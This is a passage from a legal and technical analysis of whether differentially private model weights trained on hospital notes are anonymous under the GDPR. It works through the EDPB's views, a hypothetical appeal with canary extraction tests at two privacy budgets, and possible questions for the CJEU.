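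Other parts of the reply are less helpful to the claim. The EDPB lets contracts supplement technical measures but not replace them, as it does in its later draft guidelines. Contracts carry some weight here because the Commission would impose them through a binding legal act and Alphabet could verify compliance. A licence that a company writes for its own model has no such backing. The EDPB also expected that giving the data to AI chatbots would affect which means of re-identification are reasonably likely to be used.

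The Digital Markets Act requires anonymity only for the person who typed the search. If the search names somebody else, the GDPR still protects that person, and both Alphabet and the recipient must comply with it. No equivalent rule applies to the company's model, so for the whole model to fall outside the GDPR, it must be anonymous for the patient's sister and her doctor too.

Talus warned that the comments were specific to this law, might not be sufficient elsewhere, and were not a general endorsement. The Commission has since issued its final decision, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*. The Commission says technical measures play an essential role in the decision.

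### The findings a court would need

Nobody seriously disputes the post-processing theorem, so the judge does not have to decide whether it is true. The judge has to decide whether it covers the model in the case, and whether the limit it preserves is low enough. That requires findings on ten points:

1. What exactly did the company release? The answer should list every file, including any base model, scores, settings and sample notes.
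2. Whose personal data went into the release? Besides patients, this may include relatives, staff, people in the base model's training text, and patients whose notes the company used only to choose its settings.
3. Does the guarantee cover everything about each person? If the privacy unit is smaller than a person, an expert has to convert the guarantee.
4. What is the total budget for everything released from the same notes? This includes earlier versions, published statistics, and trial runs that influenced the final choice.
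5. How likely is identification for the person most at risk? The court needs the chance that an attacker learns a particular fact about her, along with the chance of guessing that fact without her data.
6. Did the software do what the proof assumes? The evidence should cover how it drew batches, clipped gradients and generated noise, and what happened to the random seed.
7. What leakage could the attack tests have detected?
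8. Who can obtain the model, and what might they already know?
9. What is the model for? Besides its rule on models built to supply personal data, the EDPB sees no need for further tests where a dataset clearly serves to evaluate or influence a specific person.
10. Who checked all this, and were they independent of the company?

The last point is difficult because Europe has no agreed method for such assessments. The EDPB encourages scientific expertise, but its draft guidelines do not refer to any existing standards on privacy risk and de-identification, according to Brännvall and colleagues. They counted at least 13 requests for a risk assessment methodology among the 62 published replies to an earlier consultation, on pseudonymisation. They also point to banking, where rules require someone independent to validate risk models. A court can appoint its own expert, but two experts could reasonably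 use different attacks and reach different conclusions.

Strength on one point can sometimes make up for weakness on another. For example, a larger privacy budget may be acceptable if only one customer with strong security receives the model. But good tests cannot make up for leaving out a group of people, because a test on patients does not show whether staff are protected.

### One hospital, two guarantees

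Suppose a general hospital has 300,000 notes on 25,000 patients, exactly 12 for each. It wants a generator that invents notes for teaching. It takes a public base model, trains a small set of additional weights on the notes with DP-SGD, and publishes only those weights. Users have to get the base model from its developer and run the two together.

The hospital chose its training settings using public medical text and publishes no scores or other statistics computed from the notes. It removed names with a software filter that it knows is imperfect. An independent laboratory inspected the code, watched the training and confirmed that the hospital destroyed the random seed. The authority still considers the weights personal data and orders the hospital to stop distributing them. The hospital appeals under Article 78.

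The guarantee is ε = 3 for each note in the first version of the case and ε = 1 for each patient in the second, with δ at one in a hundred million in both. For a patient with 12 notes, group privacy raises the first version's ε to 36, compared with 1 in the second. The δ term of the group privacy formula then exceeds 1, so the formula sets no limit for that patient in the first version.

The hospital's expert can get tighter limits by treating each run as a single release with Gaussian noise and using the full privacy curve. For one note at ε = 3, the shift μ is about 0.55, and for 12 notes it is 12 times that, or 6.6. For one patient at ε = 1, μ is about 0.2. These are the resulting limits on an attacker's chance of being right about a patient:

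| What the attacker guesses | Chance without her notes | Limit at ε = 3 per note | Limit at ε = 1 per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether her notes were in the data | 50% | 99.95% | 54% |
| A diagnosis nobody suspects | 1% | over 99.9% | 1.7% |
| A diagnosis people already suspect | 30% | over 99.9% | 37% |
| A random 12-digit number in all her notes | 1 in a trillion | 33% | 4 in a trillion |

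The laboratory also tested the model with canaries. It wrote 12 notes for each of 2,000 invented patients and gave each patient a random 12-digit number that appeared in all 12 notes. It added the notes for half of these patients to the training data and held back the rest.

In the first version, the attack flags 400 of the 1,000 planted patients and 10 of the others, and the model correctly completes 30 of the planted numbers. Leaving aside δ and the role of chance, the flags show that ε for a whole patient is at least ln(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. This is consistent with the hospital's guarantee, which allows an ε of up to 36. The model leaks even though the software worked as described, because the hospital protected the wrong unit.

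The appeal should fail in this version. The guarantee sets no useful limit for a patient, and the completed numbers are direct evidence that an attacker can extract facts that recur in a patient's notes. If the tests had found nothing, the case would have been closer. The EDPB does not insist on differential privacy, so the hospital could have relied on the tests and the name filter alone. Its differential privacy proof would have added almost nothing to that argument.

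In the second version, the attack flags 15 planted patients and 10 others, and the model completes no numbers. An ε of 1 would allow about 27 flags, so the result is consistent with the guarantee. The court still has to decide whether the limits are low enough. A rise from 30% to 37% in the chance of guessing a suspected diagnosis would seldom lead anyone to treat a patient differently. But if the limit were calculated from ε and δ alone, it would be 74%, which might change how someone treats the patient. The outcome could therefore depend on whether the court accepts the expert's calculation from the full curve.

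The hospital's claim is harder to support for people who appear in other patients' notes. If two relatives' notes mention a patient, her μ rises to about 0.6, and the limit for the unsuspected diagnosis rises from 1.7% to about 4%. A doctor who treated 500 of the patients has a total ε of 500, which is too high to protect her, so her protection depends on the name filter. The laboratory could test the filter by inserting invented doctors into the notes before filtering and then checking whether the finished model reproduces their names.

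The base model is a separate problem because its training text contains personal data that no differential privacy guarantee covers. The hospital will argue that it publishes only the additional weights, and the authority will reply that these are useless without the base model, so the court should assess the two together. If the court agrees with the authority, the hospital will need evidence about a model it did not train.

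| Finding | ε = 3 per note | ε = 1 per patient |
|---|---|---|
| What is released | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Every source of personal data | Open for staff, relatives and the base model | Open for the same people |
| Protection per person | Fails | Succeeds for patients, not for staff |
| Total budget | Fails, at 36 per patient | Succeeds if the hospital releases nothing else from the notes |
| Most exposed person | Fails | Probably succeeds for patients, if the court accepts the full curve |
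| Verified implementation | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Validated tests | Show leakage | Support the guarantee |
| Recipients | Fails, since anyone can attempt extraction | Succeeds for patients |
| Purpose | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Independent expertise | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the second version, the court could find that the additional weights are anonymous with respect to the patients. It could not set aside the authority's order on that basis alone, because one identifiable doctor is enough to keep the file under the GDPR. The hospital would first have to show that its filter, or something else, protects the staff.

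### Questions for the CJEU

The judge in the second version might want the CJEU's help. The CJEU would not say whether an ε of 1 is small enough for this model, so the judge could put the disputed points in general terms:

1. Are a model's weights personal data under Article 4(1) of the GDPR because someone can use them to infer information about a person, if the same inference would be possible from a model trained without that person's data?
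2. Can a proven limit on how far the training depends on any one person's data, with evidence that the software respected it, be enough to show that the likelihood of identification is insignificant? Or must the finished model also have withstood attacks?
3. When a court assesses that likelihood, does it matter how much the model raises an attacker's confidence, how confident the attacker ends up, or both?
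4. Must someone who publishes additional weights for an existing model also show that the existing model is anonymous, if the public can already obtain it from another source?
5. Are the weights personal data for the developer merely because it keeps the original records?
6. If an authority treats the publication of weights as processing of personal data, does Article 5(2) require the developer to prove that they are anonymous, or must the authority prove that they are not?

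The first question matters most for the value of differential privacy. If the answer were yes, no privacy budget could make a useful medical model anonymous. If it were no, EU law would align with the EDPB's with-and-without comparison.

On the second question, the CJEU would probably tell the national court to consider all the objective factors, rather than approve or exclude a technique by name. The hospital could then rely on its proof, but the proof would not be conclusive. The expert would know from the third answer which figures to calculate.

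The fourth answer could decide the hospital's appeal without anyone examining its privacy budget, and it would also affect most other developers who adapt existing models. The fifth would settle whether a hospital can publish such a model without a legal basis while it still holds the medical records it must keep.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete, for example because the developer has deleted the notes and a new attack has cast doubt on its old tests. The developer loses such a case if it carries the burden, but if the authority carries it, patients bear the risk that nobody can now establish what the weights reveal.
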